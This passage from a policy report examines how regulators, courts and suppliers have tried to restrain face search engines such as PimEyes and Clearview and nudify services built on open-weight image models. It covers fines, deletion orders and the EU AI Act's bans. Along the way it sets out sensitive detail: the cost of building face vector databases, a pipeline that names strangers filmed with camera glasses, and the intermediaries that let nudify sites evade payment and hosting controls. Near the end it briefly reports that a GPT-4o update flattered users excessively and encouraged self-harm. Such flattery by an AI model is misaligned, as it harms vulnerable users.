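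PimEyes has changed its defence. In 2020 its founders accepted that European law restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, but argued that PimEyes identified nobody because it attached no names to faces. According to Solomon, the company told IrpiMedia in 2025 that it did not process biometric data and used "photo indexing" to compare images. In August 2026 its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, offered "advanced face recognition technology" and described the service as "GDPR Compliant".

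The denial is hard to believe on technical grounds. In *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?*, a technical opinion for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Lewandowski (2025) explains that ordinary image search engines compare features such as outlines and colours. Given a black-and-white portrait, Google and Bing found black-and-white portraits of different people in similar poses. PimEyes compares face vectors, which is how it matched an old photograph of Dylan without a beard to one in which he had a beard.

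Picking one person out of hundreds of millions is identification in any ordinary sense, and the links PimEyes returns often supply the name. This weakens the founders' argument about names, though it is one of their better arguments, because the GDPR's strict rule on biometric data applies only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely.

In the second case, Matthias Marx, who had also complained about Clearview, filed a complaint against PimEyes in Hamburg on 31 July 2020. The authority told noyb in August 2022 that it could not enforce a decision, and that Poland was not responsible unless someone proved that PimEyes still had an establishment there. In October 2024 it asked for documents from four years earlier. It decided the case on 7 November 2025, more than five years after the complaint.

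The Hamburg authority considered PimEyes unlawful and thought the company should have answered Marx's requests for access and deletion. It then sent PimEyes an "information letter" and closed the case, because the company appeared to be in Dubai and did not reply to enquiries. According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the authority apparently never checked whether any of the addresses on the website were real.

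Marx sued the authority on 30 April 2026 with support from noyb and the Chaos Computer Club. In its announcement, *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026), the Club complains that the authority dropped the case merely because it suspected it could not enforce any measures. noyb suggests freezing the company's funds in Europe, ordering its service providers to delete data, or acting against its Georgian managing director. If Marx wins, the authority will have to reconsider his complaint. No judgment had been reported by early December.

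Hamburg's position is understandable, since four other authorities had failed to collect anything from Clearview. But it is weaker for PimEyes, which has paying customers in Germany. Their payments have to go through a bank or payment company, and a formal order might have given that company a reason to stop processing them.

### Services with no visible operator

PimEyes at least has a known owner. In 2025 IrpiMedia tested other inexpensive face search tools and found that some matched people to police mugshots, sex offender registries and online news archives. Users could reach some of them through Tor, a browser that hides their location. Solomon reports that these services often operate anonymously, take payment in cryptocurrency and use hosts in places such as Belize.

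A regulator who wanted to fine such a service would not know whom to name in the decision. Freezing its funds would also be difficult, because cryptocurrency payments need not go through a bank. The investigation did not establish how many people use these services or how well they work, but even a search limited to mugshots can do serious harm, for example by wrongly matching someone to a sex offender or by turning up an old arrest that never led to a conviction.

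Even a service with a public brand may secure its pictures poorly. *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (Arntz, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a researcher had found an exposed database belonging to ClarityCheck, a people-finder service. *9 millions de photos exposées* (Bada, 2026) adds that the database had no password and that its address appeared in the website's code. Anyone who noticed the address could have copied the collection, and no later order to ClarityCheck would erase those copies.

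### Glasses that name a stranger

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built a system on top of PimEyes to identify people filmed with Meta's camera glasses. When the glasses filmed somebody, the students' software searched for the face, used a language model to work out a name from the linked pages, and looked the name up in American directories of personal details. In their video, they greeted strangers on public transport as if they had met before. They did not release the software, and they published advice on opting out of the services it used.

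The video showed successes, so it is weak evidence of how often the system worked. It is better evidence of how little the students had to build, because PimEyes had already trained the face recognition model and collected the photographs.

The students' system depended on PimEyes. If PimEyes had closed or blocked automated searches, the glasses would have stopped naming people until the students found a replacement. Acting against one search engine can therefore disable many products built on it, at least for a while.

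### What is hard to copy

A new operator can download a capable face recognition model, and storing the face vectors is cheap as well. A computer commonly uses 4 bytes for each number, and Clearview's vectors have 512 numbers:

- One face: 512 × 4 bytes = 2,048 bytes, or about 2 kilobytes
- One billion faces: about 2 terabytes
- 70 billion faces: about 140 terabytes

An ordinary hard disk can hold 2 terabytes, and fewer than ten large ones can hold 140 terabytes. Searching that many vectors quickly takes more equipment, but an operator could store them without Clearview's resources.

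Photographs take up much more room. ClarityCheck's 9 million pictures filled 450 gigabytes, according to Bada:

450 gigabytes ÷ 9 million = 50 kilobytes per picture

At that size, a picture needs about 25 times as much storage as its vector, and 70 billion pictures would fill 3,500 terabytes. An operator could keep only the vectors and links, but it would still have to download every picture once to compute its vector.

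Finding the pictures takes even more work. Lewandowski points out that pictures contain no links to other pictures, so a crawler has to go through ordinary web pages to find them. A face search engine saves storage by discarding the text, but it has to visit the same pages as Google, whose searchable index held about 400 billion documents in 2020. Only Google, Microsoft, Yandex and Baidu have nearly complete indexes of the web, which Lewandowski attributes to the enormous cost of building and updating them. Their crawlers run on thousands of computers. Websites often block crawlers that use up their capacity without bringing visitors.

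PimEyes shows that a face search engine can be useful without covering the whole web. In 2018 it claimed to analyse more than 1 terabyte of photographs a day. If each photograph took up 50 kilobytes, PimEyes could download a billion in 50 days at that rate, but 70 billion would take nearly ten years. Collecting that many pictures of faces would take longer because many pictures online show no face.

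Its early income is the best available evidence on cost. The founders said in 2020 that they had about 350 subscribers and little demand for automated searches. Even if every subscriber paid the highest price, they would have brought in little:

350 × €23 = €8,050 a month

By then PimEyes claimed 900 million faces, nine times as many as in 2018. The founders may have had investors or grants, and they had an incentive to exaggerate the size of the database and play down their sales. But two people working on a hobby project had built a search engine that recognised 93 of 94 politicians, so the cost cannot have been prohibitive.

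Keeping a collection current is harder for a small operator. Lewandowski notes that users uploaded 95 million pictures a day to Instagram in 2016. At 50 kilobytes each, they would total 4.75 terabytes a day, almost five times what PimEyes said it analysed from the entire web two years later. Some of those pictures were private or didn't show people, but Instagram is only one site.

An out-of-date collection still works for many purposes. Adults' faces change slowly, and a stalker may need only one old page with a name on it. PimEyes found pictures of Daniela Klette, the German terrorist who had been in hiding for decades. Deleting Clearview's database would remove something a rival would need years and a good deal of money to rebuild, but it would do less for someone whose face is already in a smaller database.

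### The EU's ban on scraping faces

Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans companies from selling, putting into service or using AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". Scraping is untargeted when a program collects whatever faces it comes across instead of looking for particular people.

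The rule is simpler to apply than the GDPR because a regulator does not have to weigh the company's interests against those of the people in the pictures, or decide whether a search amounts to monitoring. A company also cannot rely on the pictures being public, since the ban is aimed at pictures from the internet. Koever (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, finds it very likely that PimEyes uses the banned technology.

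PimEyes could repeat that it does not do face recognition, but its website makes that claim difficult to maintain. The ban covers systems that create or expand a database, so another company that stopped collecting before the ban took effect could make the better argument that it was only searching old data. PimEyes could hardly argue this while it offers to alert users when their face appears somewhere new.

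The ban may be less useful against Clearview. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that supply AI systems in the EU, or whose systems produce results used there. PimEyes sells to people in Germany, where a subscription costs €32.90 a month and allows 75 searches a day, according to Koever. Clearview can argue that its searches are for American police, even when they return a picture of somebody in Lyon. The GDPR's monitoring clause gives regulators a firmer basis for acting against Clearview.

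### Fines that shrink with the company

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover. For large companies the higher figure applies, as under the GDPR. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the AI Act uses the lower one. The effect is easiest to see with invented turnovers:

| Yearly turnover | Highest GDPR fine | Highest AI Act fine |
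|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €20 million | €70,000 |
| €10 million | €20 million | €700,000 |
| €50 billion | €2 billion | €3.5 billion |

Lawmakers wanted to spare European start-ups from ruin, which makes sense for most of the Act's duties but less so for a company whose whole business is a forbidden practice. With a turnover of €1 million, such a company could treat a €70,000 fine as a cost of staying open. But a company may be more likely to pay €70,000 than €20 million, and an order to stop would matter more than either fine.

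### A ban without an enforcer

The ban on untargeted face scraping took effect on 2 February 2025, but national authorities have to enforce it, and Germany had none in place for nearly 18 months. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, according to Bundesrat (2026), a German government bill, and the Act's rules on fines began to apply on the same day. Germany was almost a year late. Its implementing law, Bundesgesetzblatt's *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* (2026), made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, the main authority. It took up the role on 29 July 2026, as Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced.

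In October 2026 the German regulator told Koever that it had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not comment on current or planned proceedings. Even without a complaint, it could ask PimEyes for information and documents and decide whether the ban covers the service. As of early December no authority in the EU had announced a fine or an order under the ban. The German regulator has had its new powers for only a few months, so its silence does not yet mean that it has decided against a case.

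The Bundesnetzagentur has no experience with PimEyes, while two German data protection authorities have had files on the company for years. A speaker at a Science Media Center briefing criticised the German plans because the AI Act assigns sensitive areas such as biometrics and law enforcement to data protection authorities. That part of the Act concerns permitted high-risk systems, so it does not clearly cover a banned commercial service. But the Hamburg authority has already concluded that PimEyes is unlawful under the GDPR, and the Bundesnetzagentur would benefit from asking Hamburg for its file.

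The German government also plans to let the federal police and the migration office compare faces with pictures on social media, Biometric Update reported in April 2026. A statement published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, notes that the ban applies to police as well as private companies. Lewandowski concludes that such a search is impractical without a database, because checking the web afresh for each suspect would take years. Parliament's research service largely agreed in January 2026 but thought the law might allow a database in some situations, according to a later Bundestag paper.

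Civil society groups fear that the agencies would hire Clearview or PimEyes. The government could instead try to build a database that falls outside the ban. That would require a narrow reading of Article 5(1)(e), which PimEyes could then use in its own defense.

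## "Nudify" services built on openly available image models

A nudify service turns a photograph of a real person into a fake nude or sexual video. The customer supplies the photograph, and the operator can use an image model that somebody else has trained and published, so the operator does not need to collect millions of pictures before it can sell anything, as a face search engine does. This makes nudify services the closest existing test of whether authorities can restrain small operators who misuse open-weight models.

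### What an operator needs

*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), a study of why technical safeguards fail against this abuse, counts more than 200 nudify services built on openly available image models. Safeguards that developers add to new releases do not change the old ones. Earlier releases, and versions trained to produce pornography, "continue to circulate online", according to a San Francisco complaint against several operators, as quoted by the Californian broadcaster KQED.

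Some operators may not run a model themselves. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 nudify websites and found that 5 offered their highest-paying customers an API, a connection that lets other software use the service automatically. USENIX, the computing association that published the study, points out that a customer can use the API to open their own nudify site. The new site needs little more than a web page and a way to take payment. As with the Harvard students' glasses and PimEyes, closing one supplier could disable several sites for a while.

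The operators can hardly present these sites as neutral photo editors. Nineteen of the 20 specialised in undressing women, and only half mentioned that the user should have the consent of the person in the picture.

### How large the market is

The most recent count is Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by a London research organisation. In March 2026 it found 181 websites where users could upload a picture of a real person and get back a sexualised one. Together they averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had more than 9 million. In 2023 the research firm Graphika had counted 24 million visitors in a month to 34 providers:

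- 2023: 24 million ÷ 34 ≈ 706,000 visitors per provider
- 2026: 40.1 million ÷ 181 ≈ 222,000 visitors per site

The market seems to have grown, but the two counts are not strictly comparable. The Institute included face-swap and general editing tools that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors must have come for innocent reasons. Someone who visited three sites probably also counts three times. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tracks ten leading nudify sites in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Those sites received just over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, whereas the Institute's top ten averaged about 54 million a month that winter. On Indicator's narrower measure, traffic stayed roughly steady despite lawsuits and new laws.

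Most sites give away between one and five pictures and then charge. The Institute lists prices of 10 to 50 cents for each picture bought with credits, and subscriptions of about $10 to $20 a month. Operators rarely publish their income, but one site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million to affiliates, people who earn a commission for bringing in customers. It pays them up to 40% of each sale, so the sales behind those commissions would have come to at least:

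$2.6 million ÷ 0.40 = $6.5 million

The site uses the claim to recruit more affiliates and may have inflated it.

### The suppliers

Nudify operators buy most of what they need from well-known companies. The table combines the Institute's survey of 181 sites with the survey of 85 sites that Lakatos and Mantzarlis report in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*.

| What the site needs | Supplier | Sites |
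|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery and protection from attacks | Cloudflare | 104 of 181 |
| Hosting or delivery | Amazon or Cloudflare | 62 of 85 |
| A domain name | Namecheap | 65 of 181 |
| Sign-in for customers | Google | 53 of 85 |
| Online payment | PayPal | 20 of 181 |

The Institute found no sign that these companies knew what they were supporting. The payment figure is less reliable than the others because it is based only on PayPal's name appearing on the site. When the Institute examined 28 sites more closely, it found that they passed card payments through intermediaries that settled in cryptocurrency. In 2025, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to refuse sellers of such tools. That is hard for card companies to do when an intermediary keeps them from seeing who the seller is.

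Cloudflare serves more than half the sites, but the Institute warns that operators can quickly move to another provider, so several providers would have to intervene together. Many operators also keep spare sites. The closer examination found at least 12 groups of sites that seemed to share an operator, and 80% of the domain records hid the owner's name.

One supplier did close a large site for good. In May 2025 MrDeepFakes, a fake pornography website with more than 650,000 users, announced that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that the site had lost too much data to continue. It was still closed in 2026. But MrDeepFakes was a library and forum that could not easily replace its videos and discussions, which made it more like Clearview than like a nudify tool, whose owner can reinstall the model and reopen.

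### San Francisco sues the operators

In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites under state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography. Fortune (2024) reported that the operators were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere.

He described the results in an interview with Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. By February 2026, the city had served papers on eight defendants, and two of them had settled. It expected default judgments, which a court grants when a defendant does not respond, against at least three more. It was still trying to serve another defendant. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California".

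An earlier announcement by the San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, counted sites that were either offline or no longer accessible in California. Some may have blocked Californians but kept operating elsewhere, where customers could still upload a Californian's photograph. There is no published count of how many sites came back under new names.

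The first settlement, in June 2025, was with a company called Briver. It agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such sites, according to MLex's *Websites that make deepfake porn shut down, San Francisco city attorney announces* (2025). The payment is small compared with the $6.5 million in sales implied by another service's affiliate claims. The ban probably matters more, because the city could return to court if Briver opened a new site under a different name. The default judgments may be harder to enforce, since a company abroad that ignored the lawsuit can also ignore the judgment.

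The Garante, which had fined Clearview, chose a narrower measure and blocked one nudify service in Italy. A national block can work without the operator's cooperation, but like the Californian closures, it only keeps out local customers, so customers abroad can still use the service on pictures of Italians.

### Advertisements

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, promised in June 2025 to crack down on advertisements for nudify services, and it sued an advertiser of one such app. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 such advertisements on Meta's platforms in 2025, at least 9,156 of which ran after 10 September.

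New names explain only part of this. Another audit, Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found that at least 5,909 of the ads promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta could have stopped about half of the ads by checking them against a list it already had, which would have been faster than suing a single advertiser.

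A complete ban on advertisements would leave most of the traffic. Display advertising brought 2.7% of visits to the Institute's top ten sites, social media 3.6% and search engines 25%. More than half the visitors went straight to the site. Some may have first learned of it from an advertisement, so the figures probably understate how much advertising helps a new service.

### App stores

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. The two companies removed most of them. In July Chiu sent both companies cease-and-desist letters. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reported that the letters concerned eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's.

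The group tried again that autumn with test accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that the accounts could reach 135 nudify apps, with or without parental controls. Apps that the stores later removed still worked on the test phones. The 135 apps had been downloaded 5.5 billion times and had earned $3.9 billion, but those totals are a poor measure of the nudify trade because many of the apps are face-swap or video tools with other uses.

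Three days after the group asked Apple for comment, Apple tightened its rules against such apps and against hidden features. In a blog post titled *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, the software developer Tsai (2026) objects that the apps already broke the old rules. Tsai quotes a *WIRED* investigation into more than 400 connected websites and apps that posed as everyday services such as language lessons. These sites and apps showed their sexual features only to some users, so a reviewer at Apple could approve an app without seeing them. The network had operated for about a year and at times published dozens of apps a week. Suspending a developer's account, as Apple did to Clearview, has much less effect on an operator like this one.

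### New laws against the tools

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American law holds responsible the people who post nudified images and the platforms that host them, but not those who supply the tools. The main federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, therefore does more to help victims whose pictures are already online than to hinder nudify services.

The United Kingdom has gone further. Since 29 June 2026, under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it has been a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Several details respond to problems that regulators met with Clearview and the nudify sites:

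- **What counts as a generator.** The law covers programs, electronic information and services, so a model file can qualify as well as a website. The test is what a reasonable person would think the thing is for, whatever the seller calls it.
- **Managers.** Directors and managers who consent to the offence commit it too. The Dutch authority, by contrast, has announced only an inquiry into whether it can fine Clearview's directors.
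- **Hosts.** A company that stores a generator for someone else is not liable if it did not know what it was storing and removes it promptly once it does. A warning to the host therefore has legal consequences.
- **Conduct abroad.** The offence extends to British nationals and British companies acting outside the country.

The last provision could matter for one of the busiest sites in the Institute's survey. Its operator has registered companies in England and Belize, and its terms of service specify Estonian law. One company takes the customers' money and another provides the service. Prosecutors could charge the English company, but they might have to show that it supplied the tool rather than just collecting payments. An operator with no British company or citizen behind it would be much harder to prosecute.

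A developer of a general image editor has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. The Act also requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. It is too early to see the effect of either rule. On 1 April 2026, before the offence took effect, 163 of the 181 sites were accessible from the UK. Repeating that count would be a simple test of the new law.

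The EU added its own ban to the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the ban has applied only since 2 December 2026. It covers systems sold for making such images and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent this, according to the Law Society of Ireland's description of the underlying deal in *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Older systems are not exempt, according to the information site *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

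The second part of the ban could reach the general editing tools in the Institute's survey, whose developers can claim that they never intended this use. But the AI Act's lower fines for small companies presumably apply here too. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) also objects that companies may still export systems that the EU bans at home. A European developer could then sell its tool to a site elsewhere. National authorities will have to enforce this ban, and they have not yet announced a fine under the ban on face scraping.

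### Removing models from sharing sites

Model-sharing websites let users publish variants of open models, including small files that adapt a model to one person's appearance. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 variants that imitate real people, most of them on a site called Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022:

15 million ÷ 35,000 ≈ 430 downloads per variant

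In May 2025 Civitai removed models that generate likenesses of real people. One company could do this without anyone having to sue thousands of anonymous uploaders. But Civitai could not recall the files that users had already downloaded, and each copy can produce any number of images. The British law only partly fills this gap, because it punishes people who make, adapt or supply such a file but not those who only keep one. Using one to create an intimate image of an adult without consent has been a separate offence since February 2026.

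Some of the sharing seems to have moved elsewhere. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 on a 4chan forum devoted to these images. They found 156 files for imitating 141 female celebrities, which users shared through file-sharing services and private messages. Mentions of models and related tools rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. The evidence for this is thin because their data begin after the removal and don't show how much sharing the forum had before it.

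The same study suggests that making the files harder to find may still matter. Of 17,702 requests for images, only 62 got a reply that supplied one. The true number is probably higher, because the software that classified the comments missed some replies, but people who could not make the images themselves usually failed to get them from the forum. They can still turn to commercial nudify sites, which need only a single photograph, so removing models of celebrities does little to protect a schoolgirl whose classmate has her picture.

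### The statement by 61 authorities

On 23 February 2026, 61 data protection authorities published a joint statement on AI-generated images of real people (*Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*, 2026, on the website of JOIC, the Jersey regulator). They reminded companies that privacy law applies to image generators, and asked them to build in safeguards against misuse, explain what their systems can do, remove harmful images quickly on request, and give children extra protection.

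The authorities were particularly concerned about image generators built into social media. Weeks earlier, users of X had caused an outcry by asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. Its developer, xAI, restricted the feature in January, and by late March Grok appeared to have stopped producing such images. Public requests had fallen to about 15,000 that month, compared with a total of more than 428,000 since November. The restrictions show what a large company can do when it controls the only copy of a service and has a reputation to protect. They came before the authorities' statement, so they are not evidence that the statement worked.

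An anonymous operator has no such reason to respond. The statement names no company, sets no deadline and creates no new powers. The authorities say only that they "aim to share information", including about enforcement, where their laws allow it. Sharing information could still help trace operators across borders. The Institute found nudify companies registered in Argentina and Hong Kong, whose authorities signed, but also in Belize and the Seychelles, which are not among the signatories.

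### How quickly a service can return

An operator whose app or website is removed can probably replace it within days. The network that *WIRED* investigated published dozens of apps a week, and some automated accounts on the messaging service Telegram tell customers in advance where to go if the platform removes the accounts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* finds that new versions quickly follow a removal, often using the old name to attract users. None of these studies measured how long services took to return after a closure.

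It is less clear that an unrelated newcomer could take over a large service's customers so fast. The biggest site in the Institute's survey attracted more than a fifth of all the visitors counted, and many people go directly to a site they already know. Closing the biggest site might reduce use for a while, even though its owner could rebuild the tool almost at once. Clearview, by contrast, could keep its customers more easily than it could rebuild its database.

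## Which measures work on small actors using openly available models

Authorities, plaintiffs and suppliers have tried seven kinds of measure against Clearview and the smaller services. The last column of the table covers operators who use a model that anyone can download.

| Measure | What it needs in order to work | What it achieved | If anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Assets within the authority's reach | Clearview paid none of the EU fines | Works only on a named operator with money |
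| Deletion order | A company that obeys, or a way to inspect its servers | Removal of a few people's data, but no known deletion for a whole country | Can remove a costly database, but not other people's copies of a model |
| Market ban | Sales in the territory, and a court or supplier to enforce the ban | Clearview left several markets but kept the photographs | Keeps one seller out until another arrives |
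| Lawsuit at home | A law that fits, and a defendant who can pay or must obey the court | Clearview gave up private customers in the US, but the class has received no money | Works on operators whom the plaintiff can name and serve |
| Directors' liability | Proof of what each director knew, and a director who travels or owns property within reach | No known penalty | Follows a person from one site to the next, if anyone can identify them |
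| Action against users | Evidence of who used the service | Rulings against four police forces, which had already stopped | Can reach someone who runs a model at home |
| Action against intermediaries | A supplier that the operator cannot quickly replace | Apple disabled Clearview's iPhone app, and the loss of a supplier closed MrDeepFakes | Can close a website, but does not affect private copies |

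None of these measures can delete a model that people have already downloaded. Most of them target businesses, so they help most where users depend on a business. Users of nudify services seem to, since people on the 4chan forum who could not make the images themselves seldom got them from anyone else. Closing a nudify website can therefore prevent a good deal of harm even if thousands of people still have the model.

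### Why a larger fine can change nothing

If a company treats fines as a business cost, it will care about the amount it can expect to pay:

expected penalty = chance of collection × the smaller of the fine and the reachable assets

The smaller sum counts because nobody can collect more than the company has within reach. Clearview has no known assets in the EU, and American courts would probably not let a European authority take the ones it has in the United States. Its reachable assets are therefore zero, whatever the chance of collection:

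- Fine of €20 million: chance × €0 = €0
- Fine of €30.5 million: chance × €0 = €0

On this calculation, the extra €10.5 million in the Dutch fine added nothing. The figures in the next table are invented, except for the police fine, which equals the Swedish one.

| Who owes the fine | Fine | Reachable assets | Chance of collection | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | €20 million | €5 million | 10% | €500,000 |
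| Same company, larger fine | €30.5 million | €5 million | 10% | €500,000 |
| Same company, better collection | €20 million | €5 million | 50% | €2.5 million |
| Police force | €250,000 | €100 million | 95% | €237,500 |

The fine on the police is far smaller than Greece's fine on Clearview, but it deters more because the police have to pay it. For the small company, a better chance of collection multiplies the expected penalty by five, while a larger fine doesn't change it.

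Even if American courts cooperated, Clearview's size would limit what Europe could collect. If it could pay only €10 million, France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands would be competing for that money. A larger fine might increase one country's share, but it wouldn't increase the total Clearview paid.

The formula leaves out legal fees, bad publicity, lost sales and disruption to managers' travel plans. Its result also has to be compared with the burden of complying. Clearview answered Hamburg's questions under a small threat, probably because answering took little effort, but it did not delete the faces of a whole country's people under far larger threats.

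For large companies, lost sales may matter more than any fine. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examines how EU rules change products sold elsewhere. A company that wants European customers builds a version that meets EU rules. If maintaining a second version for other countries would cost too much, the company sells the European one everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to happen with parts of the AI Act, then still a draft, particularly at large American technology companies.

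This depends on the company wanting to stay in the European market. PimEyes has paying customers in Germany, so it has more reason to stay than Clearview, which had only a few trial users.

Even if a company pays a fine, it may continue the practice. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *The Deletion Remedy* that a company will probably keep using a model it still finds valuable unless each further use brings another penalty. Authorities therefore need an order covering future conduct as well as a fine for past conduct, and the order has its own enforcement problems.

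### How far the Clearview case generalises

Clearview is an odd example of a hard-to-reach actor, since it has a New York address, lawyers, and federal agencies among its customers. The European fines went unpaid because the United States does not collect foreign penalties, not because the technology can be copied. One could therefore conclude that the case is about international cooperation and offers little evidence about replicable AI.

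This objection is largely right about the fines. The American lawsuits support it, because plaintiffs who could serve the company in New York and ask a judge to punish disobedience got Clearview to give up its private customers nationwide. The Clearview cases also do not test replication. No authority has closed the company, so nobody knows whether its customers would have moved to a rival.

Clearview's experience is a poor guide to how deletion orders would affect a service that doesn't need to collect its own data. An enforceable order to erase Clearview's database would do the company lasting damage, but the operator of a nudify site could download a deleted image model again.

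The objection that anonymous operators are even harder to reach is convincing when it comes to fines. An authority that cannot collect from a company with a registered address is unlikely to collect from someone who hides their name and takes cryptocurrency. Hamburg could not get an answer even from PimEyes, whose owner is known.

The comparison with Clearview is less convincing for other measures, because Clearview is protected by selling searches to its own government, and most small operators have no such protection. Nudify sites depend on the public being able to find and pay them. Eleven of the sites that San Francisco sued had closed within about 18 months, at least in California. Four European authorities have spent longer pursuing Clearview and have obtained less.

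The Clearview cases therefore support only the conclusion that fines do not restrain a company whose assets regulators cannot reach. They do not show that every measure fails against small actors. The nudify sites are better evidence about copying, since their operators can download what they need.

### Orders to delete a model

The European authorities told Clearview to erase photographs and face vectors but did not require it to delete its model. In other cases the FTC, the American privacy regulator, has made companies destroy models they built from unlawfully obtained data, which lawyers call model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. A face recognition model trained on photographs the company had no right to use works just as well after the company erases the photographs.

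Wilf-Townsend traces the remedy to 2019. These are some of the main cases:

| Year of order | Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | It deceived Facebook users to collect their data for targeted advertising | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
| 2021 | Everalbum | It misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept photographs after they had left | Those photographs and the models built from users' pictures |
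| 2022 | WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | It gathered children's data through a weight-loss app without proper permission | The data and the models built from them |
| 2023 | Ring | It mishandled recordings from customers' cameras | Recordings, and models unless deletion was technically infeasible |
| 2024 | Rite Aid | It used unreliable face recognition on shoppers | Images and the algorithms developed from them |

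The Everalbum case is the closest to Clearview's. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition for all users of its app outside the EU and three American states, and gave those users no way to turn it off. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that Everalbum used the photographs to build face recognition software, which it sold to businesses under another name, now Paravision. The app had already closed by the time of the settlement, so an order to erase only the photographs would have left the company with the software, its more valuable product.

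The Rite Aid case was about careless use rather than stolen data. The pharmacy chain's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how orders to delete algorithms have expanded beyond cases of unlawfully collected data, and Rite Aid seems to be an example. According to the FTC, the settlement also required the chain to tell third parties to delete the images and any algorithms they had developed from them. That can work when the company knows who received the images.

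The FTC does not always ask companies to delete their models. In 2023 it accused Amazon of keeping recordings of children who spoke to its Alexa voice assistant. Amazon could keep its existing models, but it could not train or improve others with recordings it was supposed to delete. Wilf-Townsend treats this as a different remedy from model deletion because it restricts only future models.

Deletion can come years after a company obtains the data. The dating site OkCupid gave photographs to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in 2014. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified in April 2026 that it had deleted 3 million photographs, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and had no power to impose a penalty for the violations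 it alleged against OkCupid. Clarifai had held the photographs for 12 years, and did not say how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

The FTC may now order deletion less often. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", although all options remained available, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

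### Why a deletion order cannot recall copies

A deletion order binds the company it names, and perhaps recipients that the company can identify. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor the court knows who most of the people holding copies are. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on the company's own servers, and went back to the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

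An order could still make OpenAI stop distributing such a model, and a large website such as Hugging Face might then remove its copy. The model would be harder for new users to find, but anyone who already had the file could keep using it and pass it on.

Model deletion can also be out of proportion to the wrong. Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's version a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must delete the whole model even if only a tiny part of its training data was unlawful, such as one photograph in a billion from a person who had withdrawn consent. He proposes that courts consider how culpable the company was, what each side and the public would lose, and whether a narrower remedy would do. Public weights are another reason for caution, because the developer would lose the model while misusers kept their copies.

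The remedy would do little against Clearview by itself, because the company could download another face recognition model and compute new vectors from its stored photographs. Processing more than 70 billion pictures would take a lot of computing, but much less work than collecting them again. An effective order would also have to cover the photographs.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody can recall a published model, so limits on release have to be in place before publication. The delay they can provide depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the strongest closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's own service.

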